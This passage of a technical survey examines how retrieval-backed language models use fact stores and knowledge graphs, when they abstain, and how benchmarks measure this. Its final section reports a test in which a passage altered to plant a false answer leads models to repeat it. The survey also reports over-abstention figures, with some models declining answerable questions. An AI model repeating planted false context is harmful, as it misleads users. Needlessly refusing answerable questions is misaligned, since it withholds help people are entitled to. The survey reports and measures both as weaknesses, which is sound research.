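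Such a model can still write something other than the value its store returns, even though training does little to encourage memorising the facts and the program supplies the value just when the model needs it. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-weight model looked up the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model then wrote "2013". A log would record this lookup as successful, although it did not supply the year.

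*Co-LMLM*, from July 2026, replaces the written query with a vector, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state. The values are short pieces of text linked to their source documents, so they no longer have to fit the form of a triple. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and one that adds general web pages has 2.2 billion.

When the query is a vector, someone checking an answer can read what the model retrieved but not the query itself. The mismatch in the Itakura biography is easy to spot because the query was in words. However, a variant that wrote out a question before each lookup took about 13 times as long to form a query and scored 7.5% instead of 21.7% on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions.

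### Disconnecting the store and deleting facts

If the facts are in the store, a model should lose them when the store is disconnected. The table compares models with and without their stores, and with standard models of the same size trained on similar text without a store. FActScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that Wikipedia supports. In T-REx, the model completes a sentence such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …". PopQA contains questions about little-known people and works. Different automatic judges scored the two sets of FActScore results, so these scores can be compared only within a row.

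| Model and test | With store | Without store | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory model (382M weights), FActScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Limited memory model (382M weights), T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| Co-LMLM (360M weights), FActScore | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM (360M weights), T-REx | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| Co-LMLM (360M weights), PopQA | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Co-LMLM (360M weights), SimpleQA | 21.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

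The results on biographies and hard questions support the view that the model's answers come from the store. Without the database, the limited memory model loses more than half its FActScore on the biographies, and Co-LMLM loses nearly all its correct answers on SimpleQA. But even with the database, about two-thirds of the claims in the biographies lack support.

The T-REx results are weaker evidence that the model's answers come from the database. The limited memory model still completes 38.5% of the sentences without its database, so some facts must remain in its weights. Some of these completions may be guesses rather than stored facts, since "actor" is a fair guess for any sentence that begins like the one about Jaideep Sahni. Some of the 58.1% it completes with the database may also come from its weights, because Zhao and colleagues forced a lookup at the missing word and let the model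 continue from its weights if nothing matched.

Facts that the annotation misses can get into the weights, because the model learns them like any other text. A check with Claude Opus 5 found that Co-LMLM's annotations missed 19 of 723 facts. Some of the questions that guided its training also revealed facts from later in the document. Both problems are small, but Wikipedia repeats many facts, and a single unannotated mention of a fact gives the model a chance to learn it.

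Deletion is a more selective test. TOFU, a benchmark for removing knowledge from models, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on all of them, keeping the facts in a database, then deleted the entries for 5% of the questions. On those questions, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never seen the deleted facts (p > 0.05). The model's other abilities were unaffected, whereas a leading method that removes facts by further training damaged general performance. *Co-LMLM* reports the same pattern.

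This is an easy case because it uses invented authors, whom no model could have learned about before. Zhao and colleagues also started this experiment from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had already learned about the world through ordinary training. Deleting the triple (Paris, capital of, France) from its database would therefore probably not stop it from naming Paris as France's capital.

These models aren't consistently more accurate than ordinary text retrieval. Zhao and colleagues compared a limited memory model with a standard GPT-2 model of the same size, 355 million weights, that had four Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The limited memory model scored higher on biographies (23.9 against 20.1) but much lower on T-REx (58.7 against 75.8). Zhao and colleagues suggest that passages cover more facts, and that T-REx sentences often appear almost word for word in Wikipedia. Co-LMLM also had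 mixed results against a standard model with retrieved passages. It scored higher on PopQA (50.6 against 33.9) and SimpleQA (21.7 against 15.3) but lower on T-REx (54.5 against 86.4).

Giving Co-LMLM the passages as well raised its SimpleQA score to 27.8 and its T-REx score to 86.5. It also made the answers harder to audit, because a claim could then come from the store, a passage or the weights.

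### Replacing true facts with false ones

*KARLA* reports the most direct test, on the knowledge graph YAGO. The researchers chose 400 entities, from obscure to famous, and replaced all the facts about each with those of another entity of the same kind. For instance, they replaced Bulgaria's population, area and leader with Slovakia's. They then asked 1,072 questions whose right answers were the new facts.

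Unlike a limited memory model, KARLA starts from an existing model, here Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and has one special token for each of 99 relations, so it can't look up a relation that the graph doesn't have. A limited memory model also has to copy the retrieved value into its answer, whereas KARLA's program writes it there directly, so a year can't replace a club's name at that point.

KARLA gave the new fact 96.1% of the time. The same Qwen3 model, without KARLA's training but with all of the entity's new facts in its prompt, did so 87.3% of the time. The difference was largest for the best-known quarter of entities, where the prompted model gave the new fact 77.8% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the least-known quarter. KARLA stayed between 95.6% and 97.3% in all four quarters. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong relation or entity.

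The prompted model failed in two ways. When asked what the people of Bulgaria are called, it answered "Bulgarians", although its prompt gave a word for Slovaks. It also answered that Bulgaria was created on 1 January 1946, which is neither the date in its prompt, 1 January 1993, nor the right date for the real Bulgaria. A reader who saw the facts next to that answer might well assume that the date came from them.

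The comparison favors KARLA somewhat, because KARLA was trained to do lookups and the other model wasn't trained to use facts in its prompt. *KARLA* acknowledges that the 87.3% depends on the prompt's wording, and a larger model might follow its prompt more closely. The drop on famous entities is harder to attribute to wording, since the wording was the same for all entities.

The questions were also well suited to lookups. For example, "The population number of Bulgaria is" corresponds almost word for word to a relation in the graph. Longer text depends on the store much less. In KARLA's test paragraphs, only 22% of the tokens were values from YAGO, and the model wrote the rest. The model also learned to add facts of its own, because GPT-5 mini wrote its training paragraphs and was instructed to enrich the YAGO paragraphs with general world knowledge. An example paragraph about the director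 Giuseppe Tornatore has lookups for his date and place of birth but none for "early work in documentary television". With the altered graph, a paragraph about Bulgaria could therefore give Slovakia's population in one sentence and real Bulgarian history in the next. For a biomedical graph, the instructions instead forbade unsupported facts, which is safer for a store that people are meant to check.

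A value taken directly from the store can still appear in a false sentence, because the model writes the words around it. If the program inserts "penicillin" after "the patient has never reacted to", the span matches a triple exactly, but the sentence contradicts that triple.

### When a lookup fails

The main weakness of these systems appears when the store has no answer. In that case, KARLA's program inserts a failure token, and the model completes the sentence from its weights. The researchers trained the model to do this by replacing the results of 10% of lookups with the failure token.

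*KARLA* reports a test in which the 4-billion-weight model had an empty store, so every lookup failed. The model made almost as many claims per biography as it did with the full store (39.5 against 41.2), in text of about the same length, but the share that Wikipedia supported fell from 58.9% to 33.8%. Unsupported claims rose from about 17 to about 26 per biography.

On the little-known subjects in PopQA, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 24.7%. By the threshold rule, an answer with that chance of being right is worth giving only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.33 points. At a penalty of 1, answering every question at this accuracy loses about half a point per question. Answers from the weights would be right more often for well-known subjects, so falling back on them might be worthwhile there. The sensible policy is to measure how often answers are right after a failed lookup,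 separately for different kinds of question, and to abstain where accuracy is too low.

The failure token makes such a policy possible because a program can detect it and then stop the model or label what follows. But if the interface removes the token, a reader can't tell whether "born on 3 July" came from the graph or from a guess. A better display would mark every value that came from the store and put a note such as "no birth date in the store" where a lookup failed.

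The token also doesn't show why the query failed. The graph might have no entry for that relation, or the model might have queried the wrong relation or the wrong person. A doctor asking about penicillin can't tell from the token whether nobody asked the patient about it or the model chose the wrong query.

Other systems leave even less evidence of whether an answer came from the store. When Co-LMLM's best match scores below 0.7, it continues from its weights, which its designers intended for questions the store doesn't cover. In the biography test, the limited memory model received the word "unknown" after a failed lookup, but it had not been trained in what to do next.

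A model may also never look up the fact it needs, which leaves no failed lookup to record. An examination of 100 of Co-LMLM's PopQA answers found 45 errors, and in 12 of them the model had never looked up the fact in question. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers across the full set of 1,399 questions but made 63 right answers wrong, a net gain of 2.7 percentage points in accuracy.

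### When a lookup finds the wrong fact

Of Co-LMLM's 45 errors, 32 came from lookups that returned the wrong fact. Only one came from the model failing to state the right fact after retrieving it. This is good evidence for the narrow form of the fourth claim, because the model nearly always uses what it retrieves. It also means that when the store returns the wrong entry, the model repeats it.

For example, when Co-LMLM was asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved "Bob Woodward" and gave that name. The expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, who wrote another book with the same title. At least five books share the title, so the question is ambiguous, but a reader couldn't learn that from the output.

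Approximate matching can hide a gap in the store. Suppose a hospital's store has no entry for Maria Jansen's allergies but records that Maria Janssen has none. The two queries are nearly identical, so their similarity could easily exceed the 0.6 cut-off, and the system would then report that Jansen has no allergies. The log would show a successful lookup and a real triple. Likewise, if an editor deletes a fact, the system uses the next-closest entry whenever that entry passes the cut-off.

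To use the threshold rule, a system would need to estimate from checked examples the probability that a match is right, because a similarity of 0.6 doesn't mean that this probability is 0.6. It would then need to combine the estimate with the probability that the stored fact is true. If the match is right with probability 0.9 and the fact is true with probability 0.8, the answer is right with probability about 0.72. At a penalty of 3, the system should abstain, although the stored 0.8 alone would have justified an answer. None of the stores in these experiments contains probabilities for its facts, so none of the systems makes this calculation.

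Restricting the model to exact queries doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues tried a version in which the model could write only queries that existed in the database, and its FActScore fell from 31.9 to 23.5. The restriction also hides gaps in the database more thoroughly, since a model that can query only stored facts never gets an empty result.

KARLA uses approximate matching for names, though not for relations. Its program finds the ten entities in the graph most similar to the name, and a small language model picks one of them. A person who isn't in the graph could therefore be mistaken for one who is. If the graph has several values for a relation, the program picks one at random. That is acceptable in a biography that mentions one of a singer's awards. In the hospital, a lookup for a patient's allergies might return "latex" and leave out "penicillin", even though both triples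 are in the store.

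## Answering questions over knowledge graphs that lack the answer

The fifth claim is that the system abstains when the store does not support an answer. Not every system does this; KARLA falls back on its weights after a failed lookup. Knowledge graphs allow a cleaner test than most stores, because researchers can delete a triple and know exactly which questions no longer have an answer in the graph.

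### Two ways to answer a two-step question

Suppose a user asks which country Christopher Manning's university is in. Answering this requires two triples from the graph: (Christopher Manning, works at, Stanford) and (Stanford, located in, USA). Both main methods begin with entity linking, which matches the name in the question to an entry in the graph.

In one method, a model translates the question into a formal query equivalent to "find every x where Christopher Manning works at x, then every y where x is located in y, and return y". Database software runs the query, finds Stanford for x and the USA for y, and returns the USA. As in ABDA-NL, the model does not compute the answer.

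The other method gives the model part of the graph. A program collects the triples within a few steps of Manning, which may include his co-authors, his birthplace and the founders of Stanford. These are usually too many, so the program keeps a small subgraph that seems relevant to the question, and the model reads it and names the answer. In a common variant, the model moves through the graph step by step instead. It sees the relations that lead away from Manning, picks "works at", arrives at Stanford and picks "located in". Both versions handle loosely worded questions well, but they also make guessing easy. If the triple that gives Stanford's location is missing, a model that has reached Stanford can easily guess the location.

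### Five gaps that look alike

The answer can be absent for at least five reasons, each with its own remedy.

| What is absent | In the example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An edge | No "works at" triple connects Manning to Stanford | Adding the triple |
| An entity | The graph has no entry for Stanford | Adding the entry and its triples |
| A relation type | The graph has no relation "located in" | Extending the schema |
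| The right entity link | The program starts from another Christopher Manning, who has no employer on record | Correcting the link |
| Part of the subgraph | The graph has both triples, but the program dropped one of them | Searching again, more widely |

A user may see the same empty result in all five cases. When the edge or the entry for Stanford is missing, a correct query runs and finds nothing. A program that starts from the wrong Manning also finds nothing. When the relation is missing, nobody can write a correct query, and some programs return an empty result for that too. When the subgraph is incomplete, the model that reads it can only answer "unknown", even though the full graph holds the answer. An empty result could also be correct, if Manning had retired.

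A query log can show whether no query was possible or a query ran and found nothing, but it can't distinguish a missing edge from a wrong link, because in both cases the query is valid and returns nothing. An open-world database would return an interval instead of an empty result, but the interval would also be the same in both cases.

### Right abstentions for the wrong reasons

Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, tested whether systems that translate questions into queries can at least tell when the graph lacks an answer. Their benchmark, GrailQAbility, has 50,507 questions about Freebase. They deleted entity types, relations, entities and facts from the graph, choosing little-known items more often, until a third of the questions had no answer. For each of these, a system should report either that no query is possible or that a correct query returns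 nothing. *RetinaQA* (2024) described GrailQAbility as the only dataset of its kind with both answerable and unanswerable questions.

The table shows results for three systems that Patidar and colleagues trained on both kinds of question and set to reject queries scoring below a cut-off. "Right reason" means the system wrote the correct query or correctly reported that none was possible.

| System | Missing relation: no answer given | Missing relation: right reason | Missing fact: no answer given | Missing fact: right reason |
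|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA | 90.9% | 77.1% | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| RnG-KBQA | 89.7% | 85.5% | 86.0% | 32.5% |
| ReTraCk | 87.8% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 10.8% |

When a fact was missing, ReTraCk withheld an answer in about three-quarters of cases but gave the right reason in only one in nine. It builds queries only along paths that exist in the data, so when the last fact on a path is missing, it reports that the schema can't express the question. An editor who trusted that report would add a relation the schema already has. The score cut-off makes this problem worse for TIARA because it discards some correct queries. Without the cut-off, TIARA gave the right reason for 63.7% of missing facts.

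Learning to abstain also lowered TIARA's score on answerable questions, from 82.8 when it was trained on those alone to 76.0 with both changes, because it rejected some questions it could have answered.

Abstaining too late is the more dangerous error, and these systems often made it by substituting a different relation. One question asked which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League. The question had seven answers until the researchers deleted the relation needed to answer it. A system then used the relation for the sport a league plays and returned 152 leagues. Asked which power plugs can handle more than 50 Hz, ReTraCk replaced frequency with voltage. A reader would notice either mistake only by comparing the system's query with the question.

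Two-step questions are especially prone to this because one of their relations may be familiar. RnG-KBQA gave the right reason 71% of the time when a question combined a relation from answerable training questions with a new, missing relation, compared with 87% when none of the relations was familiar.

All three systems are several years old, and stronger language models would probably write better queries. The benchmark also creates gaps in the graph only by deleting information, so it has no questions with false premises. Still, the difference between the two columns is the most direct evidence available that a system can correctly return "no answer" with a wrong explanation.

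### Why a falling score is hard to read

More recent tests delete edges and measure how much accuracy falls. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting evidence, and removed about 30% of the edges in several ways. Accuracy was measured by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned. Removing edges at random lowered F1 by 1.9 to 12.1 points, while removing those nearest the answer first lowered it by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing edges around the entity named in the question often lowered F1 only slightly, and it raised one older system's score by 24.1 points, presumably because the graph then had fewer distracting edges.

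The drop in scores also depended on whether another route to the answer remained. Removing edges near the answer lowered the scores of the four plain language models in the test by an average of 26.7 points when the supporting graph was small and 7.4 when it was large.

These scores don't show whether a system abstains. Wang and colleagues kept the original answer as the correct one after deleting the evidence for it, so "unknown" scores zero, just as an invented name does. Suppose two equally accurate systems each lose 20 correct answers per 100 questions after the deletion, and one abstains on all 20 while the other guesses wrongly. Their accuracy is still identical, but if each wrong answer loses 3 points, the second system scores 60 points lower.

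A small fall is not necessarily good either. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) presents a method that lost 10.8 points as edges disappeared, compared with 14.9 to 18.2 for three others. The paper suggests that the method depends less on any single edge because it reads a whole subgraph, encoded by a neural network. That may be right, but a model that remembers the answer would be just as robust. Zhou (2025) reports in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that current systems reason poorly when knowledge is missing and often rely on memorised facts. To test the fifth claim, researchers have to count abstentions separately.

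### How often a model admits that the answer isn't there

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tested Llama-4-Scout, an open model from 2025, on three sets of questions. WebQSP contains real web searches answered from Freebase, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) adds further conditions to such questions, and PUGG contains Polish questions answered from Wikidata. For each question, a program selected a subgraph, typically of about 20 triples for the two English sets and far more for the Polish one. The model had to name entities from that subgraph or reply "unknown".

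The program often left the answer out, which is the last of the five gaps. The table gives the results on the test questions.

| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the subgraph | 63.0% | 39.9% | 47.7% |
| Abstained when it was absent | 39.1% | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| Abstained when it was present | 3.6% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Wrong answers, among those given, when it was present | 38.7% | 42.4% | 42.5% |

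Counting the training and validation questions, the model abstained in 36% to 57% of the cases where the answer was absent from the subgraph. In the rest it named something from the subgraph, which was always wrong, so the hallucination rate among answers given is 100% by definition. The share of all such questions that got a wrong answer is more informative. It was 61% on WebQSP, 45% on CWQ and 60% on PUGG.

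The model's "unknown" is nevertheless a good sign that the subgraph lacks the answer. These rates imply that the answer was absent in 86% of the cases where the model abstained on WebQSP, 88% on CWQ and 98% on PUGG. But the subgraph also contained no right answer for 27% of the questions the model did answer on WebQSP, 43% on CWQ and 40% on PUGG, so a user can't assume that the subgraph supports an answer the model gives.

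Even when the answer was available, about four in ten of the entities it named were wrong. Across all questions, 51% of the entities it returned were right on WebQSP, and 28% on each of the other two datasets. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong entity, it roughly breaks even on WebQSP and loses 0.43 points per entity on the others.

A stronger model would probably do better, and the subgraphs were small. Larger subgraphs would contain the answer more often, but they also give the model more wrong candidates. (Conformal prediction, which a later section covers, offers a way to bound how often a set of retrieved paths misses the answer.)

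### Checking the answer against the shape of the graph

Sawczyn and colleagues address this problem with KG-Guard, a separate detector that checks each entity the model names. It marks the entities from the question and the proposed answers in the subgraph, adds a node for the question, and connects that node to the entities the question mentions. A small neural network then passes information between neighbouring nodes twice, so each proposed answer gets a description of its surroundings. From this description and the question, the detector estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

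KG-Guard's F1 for finding wrong answers was 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on CWQ and 84.3 on PUGG. These scores overstate how well it works, because most answers in the last two sets were wrong. A detector that labels every answer wrong would score 65.9, 83.5 and 83.5. Accuracy is a fairer measure. KG-Guard judged 86%, 84% and 79% of the answers correctly, compared with 49%, 72% and 72% for labelling every answer wrong. It is therefore very useful on WebQSP and moderately useful on the other two.

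On WebQSP, KG-Guard also did much better than a language model asked to check the answers. It caught 81% of the wrong answers, compared with 45% for GPT-5-mini, and about the same share of each checker's warnings were false alarms. But when Sawczyn and colleagues switched to a different answering system, GPT-5-mini had the higher F1 on all three datasets.

KG-Guard's probabilities were off by an average of 0.02 on CWQ, 0.05 on PUGG and 0.08 on WebQSP, which is close enough for many uses of the threshold rule. It is one of the few components in this area that can supply a usable p for a whole answer. To train the detector, the owner has to label answers from the system in use, because Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new one for each combination of model and retrieval method.

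They also sent the detector's warnings back to the model and let it revise its answers. On CWQ, the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 51.1% to 68.8%. Since only 39.9% of the test questions had a right answer in the subgraph, the score apparently also counts abstentions as correct when the subgraph held no right answer. If so, part of the gain comes from turning wrong answers into abstentions, as the fifth claim requires. However, the detector doesn't identify which of the five gaps caused an error, and it doesn't check abstentions.

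### A system that gives reasons

In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a model to choose whether to answer, ask the user or abstain, and to justify its choice from a graph. Asking is useful because questions sometimes omit facts needed to answer them. Someone who asks "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" may be able to say how long they have been employed, which no store records.

Baidya built the graph automatically from policy documents, Wikipedia passages and contracts. The graph also contains placeholders for information that a user would have to supply, such as (pension plan, requires, unknown). A version of Mistral-7B trained on examples receives the question with nearby triples and writes four steps of reasoning, a decision and a justification. The model is supposed to answer if there is a complete path through the graph, ask a question if the user could supply a missing link, and abstain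 if the graph has no relevant node.

On 5,218 test cases, the model recognised 58.1% of those where it should abstain. The best of three systems without this training recognised 13.3%, though on a different and smaller test. The trained model's F1 was 71.2 for answering, 63.4 for abstaining and 32.6 for asking, an average of 55.6. It chose correctly for 78.4% of single questions but 25.6% of those later in a conversation, which is worse than choosing at random. Baidya attributes this to a length limit that cut off the earlier turns.

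Even these figures may be too high. Baidya used the correct label when preparing the input, so questions labelled "answer" always had an empty list of missing information. If the test cases were prepared like the training cases, the list revealed part of the solution.

All 5,218 outputs contained a justification in the required format, but Baidya didn't measure how many of the justifications were true. The worked examples show that some were false. One question was whether a contract allows "the receiving party" to share information with employees. The contract contained the answer, but the model decided to ask the user because the graph had a placeholder attached to "receiving party". That placeholder came from an unrelated question about the same text. For a question about Iceland's GDP, the graph held only that Iceland is in the North Atlantic and is known as the land of fire and ice.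 The model treated these facts as sufficient, and the component that writes the answers then invented a figure.

The correct decision that Baidya describes as the cleanest was to abstain on whether a contract prohibits reverse engineering. The search found no relevant nodes, and the model explained that the topic was "entirely absent from the knowledge base". This was true of that contract, but it is unsafe to infer from an empty search that a document doesn't cover a topic. While preparing the data, Baidya discarded 14,386 answerable questions, nearly half of the total, for which the graph returned nothing. The documents contained the answers, but the program that built the graph had failed to capture them or to find them again. The test set therefore leaves out the cases in which it would have been wrong to abstain because the graph returned nothing.

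A safer justification would report only what the program did, such as "no node matched 'reverse engineering'", which the program can copy directly from its log. Someone would still have to check the contract itself to find out whether it mentions reverse engineering.

### Letting the model fill the gaps

Abstaining may be wasteful when the model knows the missing fact. If the graph lacks (Stanford, located in, USA), any current model can supply it. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) presents a system that does this. When it reaches a gap in the graph, the model writes the missing triple from its weights and continues. The paper also reports that Think-on-Graph, which can only follow triples already in the graph, did worse with 40% of the critical triples removed than the model did with no graph.

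*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) compares these systems using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 questions from each of two sets. It also introduces TGComplete, a more cautious system that adds a triple only if retrieved text supports it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 40% deletion.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 13.0 | 39.7 |
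| Think-on-Graph (walks only) | 10.7 | 20.7 |
| Generate-on-Graph (fills gaps from its weights) | 39.3 | 64.0 |
| TGComplete (fills gaps from text) | 38.3 | 68.3 |

The accuracy gain over walking the graph alone is large, but the invented triples explain little of it. Of the 507 triples that Generate-on-Graph added on CWQ, only 2.6% exactly matched one the researchers had deleted. On WebQSP, 13.5% of the 370 added triples did. Kang and colleagues then traced each right answer. On CWQ, 66% could be reached through true triples still in the graph, and only 3% depended on an added triple without support in the text. No path led to the remaining 31%, so the model must have produced them directly from its weights.

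This is the mixing of sources that a legible store is supposed to prevent. In nearly a third of the right answers, the path led to something other than the answer, and a user who sees the graph, the path and the answer cannot tell. TGComplete doesn't solve this either. It adds a triple only when there is evidence for it, but the model can still answer when no triple is added, and 30% of its right answers on CWQ also had no path supporting them. When two people checked 120 answers without knowing which system had produced them, they could verify 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's.

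Requiring textual support also excludes correct triples. Between 76% and 96% of the correct added triples were not stated in any single passage, even after a search of the full collection of Wikipedia articles. Of the triples that TGComplete rejected, 24% on CWQ and 50% on WebQSP were correct. Lack of support is therefore weak evidence that a triple is false. The rejections did not detectably reduce accuracy in this experiment, because most answers didn't depend on the rejected triples, but the samples were too small to rule out a difference of several points.

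A system can also fill gaps using patterns in the graph itself. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) uses link prediction, which scores possible triples by their similarity to the ones already stored. The predicted triples are inferred from the graph rather than recalled from the model's memory, but nobody has recorded them as facts. Removing link prediction lowered accuracy, even on the complete graph.

A system can fill gaps and still keep its ignorance legible if it labels every added triple as the model's and, as with KARLA's fallback, someone has measured how often such facts are right. Suppose the graph gives a probability of 0.95 that Manning works at Stanford, and the model supplies Stanford's location, a type of fact it gets right 98% of the time. If the two are independent, the answer has a probability of about 0.93, and the system should give it even at a penalty of 9, noting that the location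 came from the model. If the model gets that type of fact right only 60% of the time, the probability drops to 0.57, and the system should abstain even at a penalty of 3 and name the missing triple.

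## Abstaining when the retrieved text is insufficient

Most retrieval-augmented generation systems retrieve passages of text instead of triples. These passages have no probabilities attached, and the search always returns the closest matches, even if they are poor. The model itself therefore has to determine whether they contain the answer.

### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, illustrate the difficulty with the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" and three passages:

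- A: Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*.
- B: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
- C: *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

All three are relevant, but only A and B together suffice. A and C name the film and its director and contain a year, so a model could easily answer "2019". If the question becomes "Where was *Parasite*'s director born?", A and B no longer suffice, although the wording is almost the same.

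Word overlap is a poor sign of whether a passage contains enough to answer a question. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words appear in the passage. This count ranked an answerable question above an unrelated one 99% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable question about the same passage, the count ranked the answerable one higher only 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Tests that pair questions with unrelated passages therefore make insufficient text look much easier to detect than it is.

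*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question, so judging sufficiency doesn't require knowing the right answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient. A passage can be sufficient even if the plausible answer it supports is false.

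### How often models answered without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions and their passages by hand, and found the passages sufficient in 54.8% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with these labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the passages contained the right answer matched the labels 81% of the time, but a system in use can't do this because it doesn't have the right answer to check against.

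When the passages were insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly 40% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 15%. With sufficient passages, the figures were 14%, 3% and 13%. These models are from 2024, and only 52 questions had insufficient passages, but the difference is large for Gemini and Claude.

On three larger sets of questions, the strongest models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, but Joren and colleagues attribute most of them to facts the models had learned in training. Using those facts improves accuracy but makes it harder to see where the system lacks knowledge.

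Training a model to abstain can make it abstain less. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 whose passages were insufficient. On one set of questions, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples kept their answers, and a model trained only on answers never abstained.

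### Three measures that can disagree

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Accuracy among answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. Among questions whose retrieved passages are sufficient, over-abstention is the share that the system declines to answer.

Suppose two systems receive the same 100 questions, and the retrieved passages are sufficient for 60 of them. System A answers 58 of those 60, getting 50 right, and answers 32 of the other 40, getting 10 right. System B answers 42 of the 60, getting 40 right, and answers 4 of the other 40, getting 2 right.

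| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 46% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 67% | 91% |
| Over-abstention | 3% | 30% |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 0.5 points | 45 | 40 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 3 points | −30 | 30 |

System B is more accurate when it answers, but it withholds nearly a third of the answers its passages support. Which system scores higher again depends on the penalty for an error.

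Researchers can compare methods fairly by measuring their accuracy at the same coverage. Joren and colleagues did this for a rule that combines a smaller model's judgement of sufficiency with the answering model's confidence. The system answers when the combined score exceeds a cut-off, and raising the cut-off trades coverage for accuracy. Compared with using confidence alone, the rule raised accuracy among answered questions by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions. For one combination of model and questions, accuracy did not improve because the fitted rule gave the sufficiency judgement no weight.

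They did not withhold every answer whose passages were insufficient, because that would also have removed the correct answers that came from the model's weights. To make its ignorance legible, the system would also have to label those answers as coming from the weights.

### Abstaining too often

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured over-abstention in 15 models. They wrote questions about invented companies and products, so that no model could answer from its weights, and created unanswerable versions by removing the supporting passages. The benchmark has 54 answerable and 60 unanswerable questions, each in Japanese and English.

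Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on the most unanswerable questions, 95% in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also declined the most answerable ones, 15% in Japanese and 37% in English. GPT-5 correctly abstained on 90% of the unanswerable questions in Japanese and 93% in English, and declined only 4% and 9% of the answerable ones.

The trade-off is therefore less strict than the two systems might suggest. In Japanese, Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on both counts, handling only 60% of the unanswerable questions correctly and declining 20% of the answerable ones. Itai and colleagues also found that many models abstained when a large table was split into pieces and shuffled, even though every piece was in the prompt. In such cases the store contains the answer, and the remedy is to prepare the documents better.

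### Checking for gaps before the model answers

Chen and colleagues moved the decision to abstain out of the answering model. To show why this might help, they first told 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion weights, to reply "unanswerable" when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient passages, and refused up to 30% of those with sufficient ones.

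Their detector, RINSE, reads the question and passages and combines three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, which should reveal that passages A and C lack the birth year. The second measures whether the passages contain a stretch of text that could be an answer. The third comes from a small language model that reads the passages together, since the evidence may be spread across several of them.

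Across six question sets, RINSE ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones 84% of the time on average. GPT-6 Luna, a model from September 2026, scored 78% when asked directly whether the passages were sufficient. The comparison slightly favours RINSE because Luna could answer only yes or no, which produced ties, and each tie counted as half a success.

Ranking pairs is easier than deciding single cases. When RINSE decided which questions to pass on to the 12 models, the models answered 51% of the insufficient cases, down from 64%, and 78% of the sufficient cases, down from 86%. About four in five of the unsupported answers remained. An owner would have to calibrate the score before using it in the threshold rule.

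### A passage altered to mislead

A sufficiency check, however good, will not catch a convincing false passage. Setiawan tested this with three small open models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026). A program took a passage that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". It then mixed the altered passage with four others that didn't contain an answer.

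Setiawan told the models to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. When no passage contained an answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With the altered passage, they answered between 14% and 74%, depending on the model and the question set. They repeated the planted name in 63% of those answers and gave the right name in only 3%.

The models were right to treat the passages as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because the altered passage supports a plausible answer. A system needs evidence from outside the passages to detect the alteration. Setiawan tried comparing the passages with what the model could answer without them. The table shows averages over the three models and two sets of questions.

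| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58% | 92% |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 42% | 79% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 38% | 79% |
| Abstains if the model's answer from memory differs | 13% | 33% |
| Abstains if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14% | 55% |

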